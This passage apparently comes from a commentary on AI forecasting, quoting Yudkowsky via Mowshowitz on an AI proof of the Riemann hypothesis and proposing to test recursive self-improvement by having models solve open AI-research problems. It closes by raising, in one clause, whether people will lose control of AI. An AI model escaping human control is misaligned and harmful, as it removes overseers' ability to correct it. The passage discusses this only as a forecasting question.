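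A track record has to come from smaller predictions, such as those about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says this was the mathematical result people had most often named beforehand as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He argues that the methods behind it should also work on any other task with a clear test of success, including designing better AI. Researchers can check this by giving models unsolved problems in AI research and measuring whether the models' solutions beat the best human ones. If they do, Yudkowsky will have been right about how fast AI can improve, though not necessarily about whether people will lose control of it.
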